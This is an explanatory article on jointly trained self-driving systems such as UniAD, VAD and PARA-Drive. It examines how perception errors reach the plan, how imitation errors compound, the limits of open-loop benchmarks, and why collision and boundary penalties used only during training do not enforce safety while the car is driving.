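# Error propagation in jointly trained driving systems, and why safety constraints used only in training do not enforce safety

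## How a jointly trained driving system works

A self-driving car records its surroundings many times a second with cameras, and in some cars also with radar and lidar (a laser range finder). Software converts each new set of readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers have traditionally split this work into four parts. Perception finds the road, vehicles and people in the sensor data. Prediction forecasts where those vehicles and people will go. Planning picks a path for the car itself, called the ego vehicle, and control converts the path into pedal and steering commands. *Application of Multimodal Large Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides planning further, into a global stage that searches a map for a route and a local stage that adjusts to conditions on the street.

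A car is travelling at 30 km/h along a residential street. A delivery van is parked at the kerb 25 metres ahead, and a cyclist in front of the car is about to swing out around the van. In a modular system, the perception module outputs two boxes, each with a position, size, heading and label. The prediction module uses the boxes to forecast that the cyclist will move left over the next two seconds. The planner outputs a lower target speed, and the controller applies the brakes.

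Each handover has a fixed format, which makes the system easy to inspect. If the car fails to slow, an engineer can check whether the box was missing, the forecast was wrong or the planner chose badly. But the fixed formats also discard information. A box, for example, has no field for the cyclist's glance over her shoulder. The parts also have different objectives. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that engineers tune a detector for mean average precision, a standard score for finding objects, while a planner should produce safe and comfortable driving, and a better detection score need not improve the driving.

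Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction cannot forecast the cyclist's path and the planner treats the lane as empty. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, argue that because the planner has no access to the original sensor data, an error in perception "can not be recognized and cured in the planning stage". This criticism is fair for a planner that receives only a list of boxes, but less so for modular systems in general, which can pass on confidence scores and track objects over time to bridge a one-frame miss. The criticism is nevertheless widely accepted. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors, information bottlenecks and misaligned objectives, and Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) still open *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* with the same criticism. These papers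 use it as a premise in the case for joint training and do not measure it.

### One network, one loss

Joint training replaces the fixed formats with learned ones. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end driving system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change in any of the network's adjustable numbers (weights) would alter the final error. During training, the network produces a plan from recorded images, and a formula called the loss measures the plan's error. An algorithm then works backwards from the loss through planning, prediction and perception, adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If a plan fails to slow for the cyclist, training therefore changes both the planner's weights and those that process the camera pixels.

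The first such systems were single networks without separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. ALVINN, in 1988, was a small neural network that turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering command. In 2016, NVIDIA's PilotNet used a much larger network to steer from camera input alone. Researchers later put the separate parts back inside the single network, a design that Xu and colleagues call modular end-to-end. The two best-documented examples, VAD and UniAD, date from 2023. Hu, Yang and colleagues built UniAD around the planning task in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Both systems detect objects, map the lanes and forecast motion, and an engineer can display all of these outputs. In this kind of system, called a jointly trained stack, the perception, prediction and planning parts train together, with gradients (the nudges just described) passing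 between them.

The loss is a weighted sum. Simplified from VAD, it looks like this:

L = w₁·L_map + w₂·L_motion + w₃·L_penalties + w₄·L_imitation

The first two terms measure perception and prediction errors against labelled data. The third grows when a plan breaks a rule, for example by passing too close to another vehicle, and the fourth compares the plan with what a human driver did. Engineers choose the weights w. Because the terms are added together, training can lower the total while one of them stays high.

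### The street scene inside the network

VAD and UniAD first convert the images from all cameras into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a learned grid that describes the scene from above. VAD's larger version uses 200 by 200 cells for an area of 60 by 30 metres. Each cell contains a list of numbers rather than a label such as "cyclist", and later layers can detect a cyclist from these numbers.

The network then uses queries, which are learned vectors that each stand for one thing in the scene and collect information about it by attention. The network compares each query with many grid cells, weights each cell by how well it matches, and adds the weighted features to the query. One query comes to stand for the cyclist, another for the van, and others for lane lines and the kerb. A separate query stands for the ego vehicle. It collects information from the other queries, also by attention, and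 the planner decodes the plan from it.

UniAD also predicts occupancy, a grid showing which cells around the car will be full at each future moment. The van's cells stay full, while the cyclist's move forward and to the left. The plan is a list of future positions, or waypoints, typically six at half-second intervals. At a steady 30 km/h they would lie about 4.2 metres apart. A plan that slows for the cyclist might put them 4, 7.5, 10.5, 13, 15 and 16.5 metres ahead. Control software follows the first part of that path, and the network soon computes a new plan from new images.

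Hu and colleagues argue that learned queries soften upstream errors because they draw on a wider area of the scene than a box does. They present a case in which the planned path stays reasonable although the tracker has missed objects. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) object that most joint networks still run perception, prediction and planning in sequence, which leads to cumulative errors. The two positions are compatible, because a favourable example shows that a system can recover from upstream errors but not how often it does.

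### Learning from human drivers

Most of these planners learn by imitation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats driving as ordinary supervised learning. The network receives a recorded scene, and training reduces the average distance between its waypoints and the path the human driver took. The method is popular because every recorded drive supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to define good driving.

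Training a network to imitate human drivers has two well-known weaknesses. One, called causal confusion, is that the network may learn the wrong reason for the right action. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. In frame after frame, the car's speed is zero and the driver is braking, so a network can match the human almost perfectly with the rule "if stationary, keep braking". The rule fails only when the light turns green. Perception may therefore be entirely correct and still have little influence on the plan.

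The other weakness is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those that occur in use. Recordings of human driving mostly show a car in sensible positions, so small errors can grow, which is called compounding error. If the learned planner lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, the next images show a view that is rare in the training data, the next plan is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts further.

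*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can accumulate when a network imitates a human driver. Suppose the network errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the human visited. If errors had no after-effects, a drive of T steps would contain about Tε of them. In the worst case, the first error leads to unfamiliar situations where every later step is also wrong. An error at any of the T steps can then spoil up to T steps, so the bound becomes T²ε. With two decisions a second and ε = 0.001, a one-minute drive has 120 steps, and the expected number of errors is 0.12 without after-effects and at most 14.4 with them.

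Errors on real roads usually compound less than in the worst case, because a car that drifts within its lane can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss over T steps falls to uTε if the network's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, and if no single mistake adds more than u to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims at the first condition. It lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the places the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. On a public road this would put an unreliable driver in control, which is one reason to do it in a simulator. The second condition depends on the driving situation, and no algorithm can guarantee it. A driver can correct a drift towards the kerb, for example, but cannot undo a collision with a cyclist. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation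 Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case compounding is unavoidable, even for a learner that may query the expert throughout.

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in an early part of the system changes the output of a later part, and it can happen within a single pass through the network. Compounding error, by contrast, builds up over time through the car's movement. Each can contribute to the other. For example, if the system misses a cyclist in one frame, the altered plan moves the car to a worse position, where it captures the next images.

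### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network plans from recorded driving images and a program scores the plan, but the plan does not change the rest of the recording. Most results on UniAD and VAD come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, usually in a simulator. Only a closed-loop test can expose compounding error, because the next sensor input depends on where the car went.

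Open-loop tests use two main scores. The L2 error is the straight-line distance in metres between a planned waypoint and the human driver's position at the same moment. The collision rate is how often a box the size of the car, placed at each planned waypoint, overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

Both need careful handling. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that UniAD's code reports the error at one moment, while VAD's averages all errors up to that moment. If a plan is off by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 metres over two seconds, the first method gives 1.0 and the second 0.5. VAD's reported lead over UniAD, 0.72 metres against 1.03, mixes the two. When Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, scored the public releases of both with one program, UniAD came out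 at 0.66 and VAD at 0.72. (UniAD's public release is somewhat better than the model in its paper, so the scoring method explains only part of the reversal.)

A low L2 error is also weak evidence that a system uses camera input. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without cameras. Its inputs were 21 numbers: the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD with similar information about the car's own motion. This is possible because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving, by Li and colleagues' count. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues also found that the collision score, computed on the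 usual half-metre grid, counts about 2% of the human drives as collisions, although none of those drivers hit anything.

Closed-loop scores are closer to what a passenger would care about. The CARLA simulator, the usual choice, reports route completion and a driving score that is reduced for infractions. The two can diverge sharply. On one set of long routes in Jiang and colleagues' tests, an older network called ST-P3 completed 83% of the route with a driving score of 11, while VAD completed 75% and scored 30. However, a simulator's images and traffic only approximate real ones. NAVSIM, a benchmark that falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing, scores plans on real recordings for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users do not react to the car.

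### Designs in 2026

Newer designs depart from UniAD and VAD in three main ways. The first is to run the parts in parallel. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues) trains perception, prediction and planning side by side on shared BEV features, so no part depends on another's output. A missed detection therefore cannot directly affect the planner, but a fault in the shared features can still affect every part at once. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) points out that PARA-Drive was not tested in closed loop.

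Diffusion planners start from random noise and refine it step by step into one or more candidate paths. This suits situations with several good options. If half of all drivers wait behind the cyclist and half pass wide, a network that outputs one compromise path may plan something nobody would drive. With diffusion planners, the hard part is choosing among the candidates, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that how to evaluate such plans is still an open question. Vision-language-action models build the planner on a model that handles text as well as images, which adds general knowledge about unusual scenes. Guan and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation from such a model is not evidence that its path is safe.

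Companies have not settled on one design. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo still trains its own model jointly, with gradients passing through the whole model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements so that software can validate its behaviour on the road. A separate AI-based safety system monitors every path the driving model proposes, according to Waymo (2026).

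### Two separate questions

Whether the car hits the cyclist depends on two separate things: whether perception errors pass into the plan, and whether anything stops an unsafe plan, whatever made it unsafe. A better network may let fewer perception errors into the plan without adding anything that stops an unsafe one. If it recovers from 99 of every 100 missed cyclists, it still drives at the remaining one unless there is a run-time check, a step that tests the plan while the car is moving. The penalties in the training loss are not run-time checks, because the car does not compute them when it drives.

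A run-time check does not eliminate error propagation. If the check relies on the network's own occupancy grid and a cyclist is missing from that grid, the check cannot detect that a path runs through the cyclist.

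## Where a perception error enters the plan

A car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. A truck has stopped in the car's lane, with its rear end 25 metres ahead. The cameras have a clear view of the truck, but the detector misses it. If the car's plan holds the current speed, its six waypoints lie 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres ahead. The fifth is at the truck's rear end, and the sixth is inside the truck.

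A jointly trained network can have several routes from the cameras to the waypoints, and the list of detected objects is only one of them, so a missed detection does not by itself determine the plan. UniAD and VAD differ in which routes they include.

### The missed truck in UniAD

UniAD first converts the camera images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. Four modules then work on these features before the planner runs. TrackFormer detects and tracks road users, MapFormer finds lanes and the drivable area, MotionFormer forecasts paths, and OccFormer predicts occupancy.

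Each cell of the BEV grid is about half a metre across, so a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers roughly 75 cells. All later modules get their camera information through this grid, so if those cells hold the same numbers as empty road, no later module can detect the truck. Joint training does not help, because the planning loss never changes how UniAD turns pixels into BEV features. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six epochs (passes through the data), then train all the modules together for 20 epochs with the image network and the BEV encoder frozen to save memory.

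Suppose the BEV features do contain a trace of the truck. TrackFormer starts with 900 object queries, far more than there are road users on a street. Each query collects features from the grid, and the network scores how likely the query is to represent a real object. On the road, UniAD accepts a new object only if its score reaches 0.4. It removes an accepted object only after the score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so a truck briefly hidden by a passing bus stays on the list. A truck whose score never rises above 0.38 is never added, and the later modules receive no object query for it. Some cut-off is necessary because most of the 900 queries match nothing and would otherwise become phantom obstacles.

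On nuScenes, UniAD's tracker missed slightly more than half of the labelled objects (its recall was 0.467). This figure is an average over all kinds of road user, near and far, so the rate for large vehicles straight ahead may be different. But large size does not guarantee detection. Hu and colleagues list large trucks and trailers among the system's main failure cases, and they show an example in which a trailer fills the whole road and the tracker gets its size wrong.

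The missing query has different effects in each of the next modules. MapFormer is unaffected, but it cannot help, because a stopped truck is not a map element and the road beneath it still counts as drivable. MotionFormer forecasts six possible paths for each object on the list, so it produces none for the truck. Its forecasts for other vehicles may also suffer. A car approaching the truck from behind will probably swing out, but MotionFormer has no truck query from which to infer this. (It also samples BEV features near each forecast endpoint, so it may pick up a trace of the truck there.)

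OccFormer might seem to offer a safeguard, since a grid of filled space need not depend on recognising what fills it. In UniAD it does depend on the object list. For each future moment t, Hu and colleagues compute occupancy as a matrix product:

Oᵗ = Uᵗ · Fᵗ

U has one row of 256 numbers for each tracked object, and F has 256 numbers for each grid cell. Multiplying an object's row by a cell's numbers gives a score for whether that object will fill that cell. If the tracker has found a car, a cyclist and a van, U has three rows and the multiplication produces three maps, which UniAD merges into one grid. The missed truck has no row, so it gets no map. Its cells will normally come out empty even if F contains a strong trace of it, unless a neighbouring object's row happens to give a high score there. Earlier systems predicted occupancy from the scene as a whole, without an object list. UniAD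 uses the list so that its output can show which object fills which cell.

The planner also draws on the BEV features directly. It combines the ego query with the navigation command, attends to those features through three layers, and then outputs six waypoints. This route bypasses the tracker and its cut-offs, so the planner can in principle slow down for a truck that is missing from the tracker's output. If it doesn't, UniAD's last step at run time won't steer the plan away from the truck, because that step shifts the waypoints away from predicted occupancy, and the truck is missing from that too.

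### The missed truck in VAD

VAD has no tracker and no occupancy grid. It uses 300 agent queries for road users and 100 groups of map queries for lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, all of which collect information from the BEV features. A single ego query then attends to the agent queries, followed by the map queries. The planning head, a small network, converts the result and the navigation command into waypoints. In the design Jiang and colleagues describe, it receives no BEV features.

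The outcome for the truck depends on the kind of miss. If an agent query has formed around the truck but has a low score, VAD's ego query can still draw on it, because Jiang and colleagues describe no score cut-off between the two. They filter out objects with scores below 0.5 only when computing the training penalties. A truck whose score never rises above 0.38 would stay off UniAD's object list but remain available to VAD's planner. If no agent query has formed around the truck, UniAD's planner can still attend to the BEV cells where the truck stands, while VAD's planner has at best indirect traces of it, such as a map query affected by the lane line that the truck hides.

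Like the modular planners that Jiang and colleagues criticise, VAD's planning head receives a summary of the sensor data rather than the data itself, though its summary is richer than a list of boxes.

VAD's grid also extends only 30 metres ahead of the car. At 50 km/h, a three-second plan is about 42 metres long, so its last waypoints lie outside the area for which VAD has any features.

VAD uses the first set of waypoints its planning head computes as the plan, with no further processing. Jiang and colleagues present this lack of hand-designed post-processing as an advantage, and it contributes to VAD's speed of 4.5 frames per second, compared with 1.8 for UniAD.

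### How much a joint design can recover

The best evidence that learned queries preserve more than boxes comes from Weng and colleagues, who varied the planner's inputs in a simplified UniAD. Its collision rate on recorded nuScenes drives was 0.13% with BEV features and object queries, and 5.88% with only the navigation command. Adding the forecast module's boxes to the command lowered the rate to 0.97%, while adding that module's queries instead lowered it to 0.14%. These results support the claim that fixed formats discard information a planner needs, but they do not show what happens when an object has no query.

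Direct access to BEV features also helped in UniAD's own tests. When Hu and colleagues gave the planner this access, the collision rate fell from 0.56% to 0.35% one second ahead, but only from 1.64% to 1.58% three seconds ahead, where the truck is.

The evidence on missed objects comes from one scene in the supplement to the UniAD paper. A car approaches a junction at high speed, and the tracker misses it in one frame and finds it in the next. A second car has stopped to give way, and the tracker misses it in both frames. Hu and colleagues plot the planner's attention over the grid and find strong responses at both cars, including in the frames where the tracker misses them. They conclude that the planner still attends to critical objects that earlier modules missed.

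The example shows that information about an undetected car can bypass detection and reach the planner, which is impossible in a system that passes on only boxes. But attention weights show only where the planner collected information, not how that information changed the waypoints. The standing car was giving way, so a plan that ignored it might have looked just as reasonable. One could test the effect by replacing the BEV features under a missed car with those of empty road, running the planner again and measuring how far the waypoints move. Repeating this for every missed vehicle in the self-driving car's path would show how often the bypass works. The same supplement also reports the trailer case, in which the error affected all modules.

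*BeyondSight* (2026) tries to prevent misses by adding object permanence, a memory for objects that are out of view, to SparseDrive, a 2024 system that represents the scene with queries. Mean average precision for detection rose from 0.415 to 0.427, and the other tasks improved too. The planner's design did not change, so better perception can benefit an existing planner. The gain in detection is small, though, and memory cannot help with a truck that the system has never detected.

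### Correct perception that the plan ignores

Now suppose the detector draws a correct box around the truck, the forecast correctly predicts that the truck will stay still, and both appear on the engineer's screen. The plan may still run through the box. This is a separate failure, which we can call ignored perception to distinguish it from wrong perception, and a better detector does not fix it.

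The cause lies in the way the planner uses queries. In simplified form, the ego query collects a weighted sum from the agent queries:

update = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the information from object i, and the weights a are positive and add up to one. The network computes the weights from learned parameters, with no minimum for a truck in the car's lane. Even a large weight does not guarantee that the planning head will turn the sum into more closely spaced waypoints, because it learned that translation from examples. The training penalties compare the finished waypoints with the boxes the network produces, but VAD's structure contains no step that does this.

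One of VAD's own tests suggests that its planner made limited use of information about other road users. Jiang and colleagues built a version in which the ego query does not attend to the agent queries. Its average collision rate on recorded drives was 0.26%, against 0.22% for the full system. The full planner probably gained little from the agent queries, and the test probably also contains too few situations in which other vehicles matter, given how much of nuScenes is straight driving. A planner can also lack the capacity to use good inputs. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier system, ThinkTwice, as evidence that planner capacity can limit driving performance.

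In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much individual objects influence the plan. They used SparseDrive, whose planner attends to the 50 detections with the highest confidence. For each detection, they set its features to zero, reran only the planning part and recorded how far the plan moved. They then compared this influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on its position, speed, type and detection confidence. Over 81 frames and 4,016 detections, a relevant object had on average 9.5 times the influence of an irrelevant one, so newer planners do appear to respond to what they detect. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. The sample is small, and the method cannot measure the effect of a missed truck, because there is no detection to remove.

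Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's planner and left the rest of the system unchanged to examine how many crashes come from the planner not using correct perception rather than from wrong perception. The replacements were sixteen combinations of textbook methods, which search for a path around obstacles and then choose speeds that keep the car clear of the forecast positions of other vehicles. Their only inputs were UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, occupancy and road outlines, the car's own motion, and the navigation command. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives and adds other cars to the scene.

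UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, even with its correction step switched on. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be perception, planning or both. The remaining 20 fit neither description. The scenarios closest to the truck example are the 80 with a stationary car. UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 of them, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. In one scenario, the car stood 20 metres ahead, and UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner passed it on the left.

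These numbers show that UniAD's perception was often good enough to avoid a crash that its planner did not avoid. They divide the blame between perception and planning less precisely, because the two planners used the same perception network but received different images once their paths diverged. A different route or a slower approach may have given the detector a better chance. Look does show that caution is not the whole explanation, since the textbook planner's advantage was largest in the scenarios where the two cars drove at nearly the same speed. The study lacks a run with the simulator's true object positions, which could divide the 131 unexplained cases between perception and planning.

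Hand-written planners did not consistently outperform learned ones. Seven of the sixteen scored below UniAD's planner, which scored 32.0. The best textbook planner scored 41.8, but WA-JEPA, a learned system from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. A planner that relies on explicit outputs also inherits their errors in full. When another car steered towards the ego vehicle, UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn, and the textbook planner had no advantage. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road outlines often omitted the branch it needed.

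### Parallel designs and the missing object list

PARA-Drive, the parallel design by Weng and colleagues, has separate output modules, or heads, for mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning. The planning head receives the shared BEV features, the navigation command and, optionally, data on the car's own motion, but no object list.

The occupancy and motion heads do not feed the planner, but the planner does worse when the network is trained without either one. The collision rate on recorded drives rose from 0.20% to 0.64% without the occupancy head and to 0.60% without the motion head. Training the network to predict occupancy and motion evidently puts information into the BEV features that the planner uses.

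After training, engineers can switch these heads off. PARA-Drive then runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, so the car can update its plan more often. Weng and colleagues suggest running the other heads at a lower rate, or only when someone needs them for display or safety checks. This creates three difficulties for a checker:

- With the heads off, it has waypoints but no objects to compare them with.
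- With the heads at a reduced rate, its information may be out of date. At two updates a second, a car at 36 km/h travels 5 metres between them.
- Even at the full rate, a truck that is missing from the shared BEV features can escape both the plan and the check.

The display in PARA-Drive is also weaker evidence of what the planner used. In UniAD and VAD, the object queries behind the displayed boxes at least feed into the plan. In PARA-Drive, the truck may appear on the screen even though the planner did not use it, or be missing from the screen while the planner brakes for it.

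The table lists the places where a run-time check could sit in the three systems as their designers describe them.

| Possible check | UniAD | VAD | PARA-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects against an independent detector | None | None | None |
| Plan against forecast paths | None at run time | None at run time | None built in; possible if the motion head is on |
| Plan against occupancy | Soft correction, using UniAD's own occupancy | No occupancy grid | None built in; possible if the occupancy head is on |

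Only the check in the first row could reveal that the truck is missing from the network's outputs. A checker with its own sensor data could also compare the plan directly with that data.

Some designs go further than PARA-Drive. *Less is More* (2025) observes that most end-to-end systems still reconstruct the scene, but that systems in newer research learn only the features needed for driving. If such a system has no object head, engineers cannot switch one on for a check.

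### Closer coupling since 2025

Other recent designs tie perception and planning more tightly. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the planned path to determine where the network collects information. Its system, VeteranAD, starts from 20 typical paths obtained by grouping recorded human drives. At each time step, it takes the next point on each path, collects image and BEV features around that point, weights the detected road users by their distance from it, and then adjusts the point. After the last step, it selects one of the 20 paths using a learned score.

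For the missed truck, this is an improvement over VAD. A path that continues straight ahead has a point 25 metres away, where the truck stands, and VeteranAD collects camera features from that point whether or not the truck was detected. Test results support the design, though by modest margins. On NAVSIM, VeteranAD scored 90.2 out of 100, compared with 88.6 for a version that processed all points of a path at once. It still scored 89.4 without attention to the detected road users, so most of its performance does not depend on them.

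The design makes it more likely that the planner receives evidence of the truck, but it does not force the planner to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe no run-time check. They show a simulated drive in which the car leaves the road during a right turn, and suggest that rule-based constraints could help prevent such failures.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, instead address planning that ignores perception. They argue that human drivers' paths vary in ways the scene does not explain, such as personal style, and that imitating this variation weakens the link between a network's perception and its plan. They therefore use the network's own perception to supervise its planning. When a human waypoint lies close to the perceived centre line of the target lane, training replaces the waypoint with a point on that line. Training also pushes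 the plan and another road user's predicted future box apart if they overlap.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Their system completed 48.64% of the routes without a collision or other infraction, compared with 15% for VAD, which has a similar architecture. In merging and overtaking, the average success rate rose from 14.89% with imitation alone to 54.17% with all the new training signals. A version that did not imitate human paths still reached 33.40%, although its average distance from those paths was 2.89 metres. These results are strong evidence that much of the earlier weakness came from how the planner used perception, not only from what the network detected.

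The new training signals also make the planner depend more on correct detection, which Huang and colleagues list as the method's main limitation. If the network misses a truck during training, there is no predicted box to push the plan away from, and the planner is trained as if the lane were clear. The signals are no longer active on the road. The planner is less likely than before to produce a plan that runs through a correctly detected truck, but nothing in the system rejects such a plan if it does.

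## Why a penalty in training does not bind the plan on the road

Three terms in VAD's loss are called constraints. In mathematics, a constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, but VAD's terms only add penalties to the loss during training. A network can therefore finish training with a low loss and still produce plans that violate all three constraints.

### VAD's three penalties

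The collision penalty concerns the distance to other road users. For each of the plan's six waypoints, the training program takes the network's own forecasts for that moment and finds the closest road user within 3 metres. It then compares the sideways gap with a threshold of 1.5 metres and the lengthwise gap with a threshold of 3 metres:

L_col = average over waypoints of [max(0, 1.5 − sideways gap) + max(0, 3 − lengthwise gap)]

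The "max" makes each part zero once the gap reaches its threshold. The boundary penalty works the same way, with a threshold of 1 metre:

L_bd = average over waypoints of max(0, 1 − distance to the nearest road boundary)

The direction penalty compares the plan's direction of travel with the nearest lane divider within 2 metres:

L_dir = average over waypoints of the angle between the two directions

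The direction penalty has no threshold, so it slightly penalizes an ordinary lane change. A strict version would forbid lane changes.

In the earlier example, the stopped truck's rear end is 25 metres ahead, and the car's last two waypoints are at 25 and 30 metres. VAD forecasts one point per vehicle for each moment. If that point is the centre of the 8-metre truck, it is 29 metres ahead. The waypoint at 25 metres is 4 metres from the centre, outside the search range, so it adds no penalty even though the car would already be touching the truck. The waypoint at 30 metres adds a penalty of 1.5 for the sideways gap and 2 for the lengthwise gap. The average penalty over the six waypoints is 0.58.

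Jiang and colleagues write that these penalty terms act on the plan "during the training phase". Their diagram of VAD shows the penalties in the training branch, while the driving branch runs from the ego query to the waypoints without them.

UniAD has a similar training-time penalty, based on how far the car's box overlaps the forecast boxes of other road users. It also adds smaller penalties when slightly enlarged versions of the car's box overlap them. Hu and colleagues multiply the total penalty by 2.5 and the imitation error by 1. Such penalties are still in use. *MAPLE* (2026) trains its planner with collision and boundary terms modelled on VAD's, and takes its loss weights from VAD and a later system called ORION.

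### Trading clearance against imitation

Suppose a car has to pass a parked van, and x is the clearance in metres. The human driver in the recording left 1 metre, while the rule requires 2 metres. Training minimises

(x − 1)² + λ · max(0, 2 − x)

The first term is the imitation error, the second is the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 1, the loss is 1 whether the plan copies the driver or obeys the rule. The loss is lowest at a clearance of 1.5 metres, where it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the best solution breaks the rule by half a metre. In general, the minimum lies at x = 1 + λ/2 for λ up to 2, and at 2 metres for any larger weight.

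A weight of 2 is enough only because this driver left 1 metre. If the driver had left half a metre, λ = 2 would produce a clearance of 1.5 metres, and the rule would hold only from λ = 3. But the weights in VAD and UniAD are the same for every scene. (VAD's imitation error is an absolute difference rather than a square. In this example, that would make the trade all or nothing, with the penalty having no effect below λ = 1 and its full effect above it.)

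Raising the penalty's weight, λ, too far can make training worse. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, suggest a very large weight for rules that need strict enforcement. They trained a network to steer in a racing simulator, with a penalty for failing to steer back towards the middle when near the edge of the track. Raising λ at first improved both steering accuracy and compliance with the rule, but beyond a certain point training became worse, especially in the part of the network that learned the rule.

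A large collision weight can also make a planner too cautious. In one of UniAD's failure cases, the planner is too cautious about an oncoming vehicle in a dark, narrow street. Hu and colleagues suggest that a smaller weight might help, but it would apply on every other street too.

### Averages, safe scenes and missed vehicles

Training lowers the average loss over all recorded scenes, so small gains in many scenes can outweigh a serious violation in one. Suppose a change to the network brings the plan 1 centimetre closer to the human path in 999 scenes, but takes it 2 metres further past a safety threshold in one other scene. If a metre counts equally in the imitation and penalty terms, the imitation errors fall by 9.99 in total and the penalty rises by 2, so the change lowers the loss.

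Most recordings also contain little information about the rule. Human drivers usually keep a safe distance, so once the network imitates them well, its plans in those scenes incur no penalty. The penalty's gradient is then zero, so these scenes no longer change how the network responds to danger. The penalty matters early in training, when plans are still poor, and in the few scenes where the human driver came close to something.

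Ghosh and colleagues point out that a network can learn a rule only if the situation that triggers it occurs in the data, because a rule that is never triggered counts as satisfied. They compared recordings of a fixed driving pattern with recordings in which the car's position on the track varied more. The varied recordings were harder to imitate, but the part of the network that learned the rule broke it less, which they attribute to the wider range of positions.

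VAD's penalties have another gap because they use the network's own outputs and ignore low-confidence objects. If the stopped truck scores 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.5, the collision penalty for driving into it falls from 0.58 to zero. The perception loss still penalises the missed detection, and the imitation loss still favours the human driver's response. Designers can close this gap in training by using labels that give the truck's true position. Some planners do measure their distance from recorded vehicles instead of forecast ones, but no such labels exist on the road.

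### What happens on a new image

All of these weaknesses concern how well the network learns the rule. A more basic limitation would remain even if every training scene ended with a penalty of zero. Write f for the network, w for its weights and z for the camera images. Training searches for

w* = the weights that minimise the average of [imitation error + λ · penalty] over the recorded scenes

On the road, the car computes

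plan = f(z, w*)

Training adjusted the model's weights so that it produced certain plans for certain recorded images. On the road, the model uses those weights to calculate a plan from each new image. This calculation does not include the penalty or λ, and it does not search for a better plan.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and sets the car's clearance from the van to w times the width of the free road. In the only training scene, the free road is 8 metres wide. With λ = 2, training arrives at w = 0.25, which gives a clearance of exactly 2 metres. The car then meets a van on a street with 6 metres of free road, and the network plans a clearance of 1.5 metres. A penalty weight of λ = 1,000 would not have helped, because the penalty in the training scene is already zero at w = 0.25.

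VAD could also compute its penalties while driving, since its forecasts and road boundaries are available then. But computing them would not change the plan unless some part of the system acted on the result, for instance a run-time check that rejected any plan scoring above a limit.

### UniAD's correction while driving

UniAD does act on each new plan. After its planner has produced the waypoints τ̂, a solver looks for adjusted waypoints τ that minimise

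f(τ) = λ_coord · distance(τ, τ̂) + λ_obs · Σₜ D(τₜ)

The distance term holds the adjusted plan close to the original. D pushes each waypoint away from cells that UniAD's occupancy grid marks as filled:

D(τₜ) = Σ (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−r² / (2σ²))

The sum covers the filled cells within a distance of 5 from the waypoint, and r is the distance from the waypoint to each cell. Hu and colleagues set σ and λ_coord to 1 and λ_obs to 5. If these distances are in metres, a filled cell adds 2.0 to the cost when the waypoint is on it, 1.2 at 1 metre, 0.27 at 2 metres and almost nothing at 3 metres.

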